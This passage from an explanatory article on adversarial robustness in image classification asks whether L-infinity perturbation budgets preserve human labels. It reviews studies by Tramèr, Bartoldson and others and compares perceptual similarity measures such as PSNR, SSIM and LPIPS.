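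A proof of robustness can therefore guarantee the wrong answer. Tramèr's team tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it was based on the assumption that the correct label could not change within the ball.

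People also mislabel some photographs that have been attacked at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 network at this budget. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network.

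If people classified all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. That implies about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 difficult images. Accuracy on the clean versions of those images was 25% higher, according to the paper, so the raters also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong. The attack therefore did not cause all of their errors on the attacked images. The sample was small, with three raters from one team.

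The result still contradicts the assumption behind RobustBench that the usual budgets preserve every label, but it probably applies mainly to strong defences. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-100. Successful attacks at 8/255 on one defence "not infrequently" changed what people saw, though the paper gives no count. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that subtle adversarial changes to larger images also influence people's judgements.

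### How far apart the classes are

Measurements on the datasets themselves seem to tell a more reassuring story. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | Budget they consider | Smallest distance between classes |
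|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the closest images from different classes are 54 levels apart. Two balls with a radius of eight levels can touch only if their centres are within 16 levels of each other, so no ball around one image overlaps a ball around an image of another class. Assigning every input to the class of the nearest image in the dataset would therefore be right throughout all these balls, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict on the dataset.

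The distances Yang and colleagues measured don't refute Bartoldson's or Tramèr's results, because they cover only images in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other possible images may lie closer together. MNIST contains no digit with faded old strokes and faint new ones, so its classes are 0.737 apart even though an editor can turn one digit into another by changing no pixel by more than 0.4. L-infinity distance also depends only on the single largest difference, so two photographs of similar animals can be far apart if one dark pixel in the first lines up with a bright pixel in the second.

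Even so, L-infinity separates real digits better than L2 does. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3 moves it a greater Euclidean distance than separates some pairs of digits. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) makes this argument against L2 using a 7 and a 9 that are 0.996 apart in L-infinity, but adds that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

### Other measures of similarity

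Researchers have tried several replacements for norms. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for 8-bit images is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / r) decibels

where r is the root-mean-square change in levels. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* takes a PSNR above 40 decibels, together with an SSIM above 0.985, as the point where people stop seeing changes. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* uses 30 decibels. These limits correspond to root-mean-square changes of 2.55 and 8.06 levels, so a perturbation of eight levels in every coordinate passes one test narrowly and fails the other badly. PSNR is also just the L2 norm on another scale, so it gives the brightened image and the grainy one the same score.

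SSIM takes local patterns into account, but it can rate different images as similar and similar images as different. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals and only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. A slightly transformed picture of a horse scored 0.36 against the original. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, SSIM failed to match the point at which people noticed a change, and so did earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness has to move to turn one image into another.

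Learned perceptual distances compare the features that a trained network computes for two images. The best known, LPIPS, was fitted to human judgements of similarity. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an attack at 8/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 from the originals. Resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and a harmless crop of two pixels followed by resizing gave 0.074. The crop therefore had a slightly larger LPIPS distance than the attack, which was sometimes visible on close inspection.

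*RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels. At 8 levels, the standard deviation between images is 0.07, almost as large as the average, so measured distortion varies widely between images with the same L-infinity budget. According to the paper, a low LPIPS distance doesn't prove that people cannot see the change.

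Features can also change a lot when the picture hardly looks different. Sen and colleagues measured distance in the last hidden layer of Inception v3 for macaw images that people found just noticeably different. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. Some gap was inevitable because they had computed the PGD attack on that same network, but the same problem could affect any budget based on a network's features. An attacker could look for images that are close in the network's features but look different to people.

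A spatial budget limits how far an attacker may shift, rotate or bend the image. It admits changes that pixel norms wrongly exclude, but it does not limit noise. Sharif and colleagues explain why combining budgets is hard. Requiring an image to meet both limits still excludes any harmless change that either one excludes, while requiring it to meet at least one still admits any harmful change that either one admits.

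Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place two images that people label the same closer together than two images they label differently. Given one labelled example of each class, we could then classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

### The norm ball as a minimum test

The best defence of the L-infinity ball is that it gives testers a way to extend labels to altered images, since people label only the originals. Goodfellow treats a norm as a convenient tool for this. If an image of a frog still shows a frog after every change of up to two levels, a network that changes its answer within that limit has made a mistake, whether or not anyone can see the alteration. The limit is exact, any laboratory can reproduce it, and a verifier can try to prove that a network's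 answer stays the same within it.

This argument depends only on the claim that labels stay the same within the ball. The evidence supports that claim well for budgets of one or two levels and fairly well for eight levels on CIFAR-10, apart from the images that Bartoldson's team identified. Removing those images from the test raised their network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The claim is doubtful for MNIST at 0.3 and fails at 0.4. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

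Passing a minimum test doesn't show that a network classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of them confidently placed in different classes. They then asked 60 people which of the two classes fitted better. On pictures made to expose its disagreements with the other networks, each network matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

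The figures are near 50% partly because of the experiment's design. The two networks always disagree, so each answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the pair has to be 50%. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

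Training a network to resist L-infinity perturbations can also make it ignore changes that matter to people. When people altered digits within a budget of 0.3 so that their class changed, an undefended network gave the new class 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues found some of this excessive insensitivity even in networks trained with budgets below 0.1, where a perturbation is much less likely to change the class. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.
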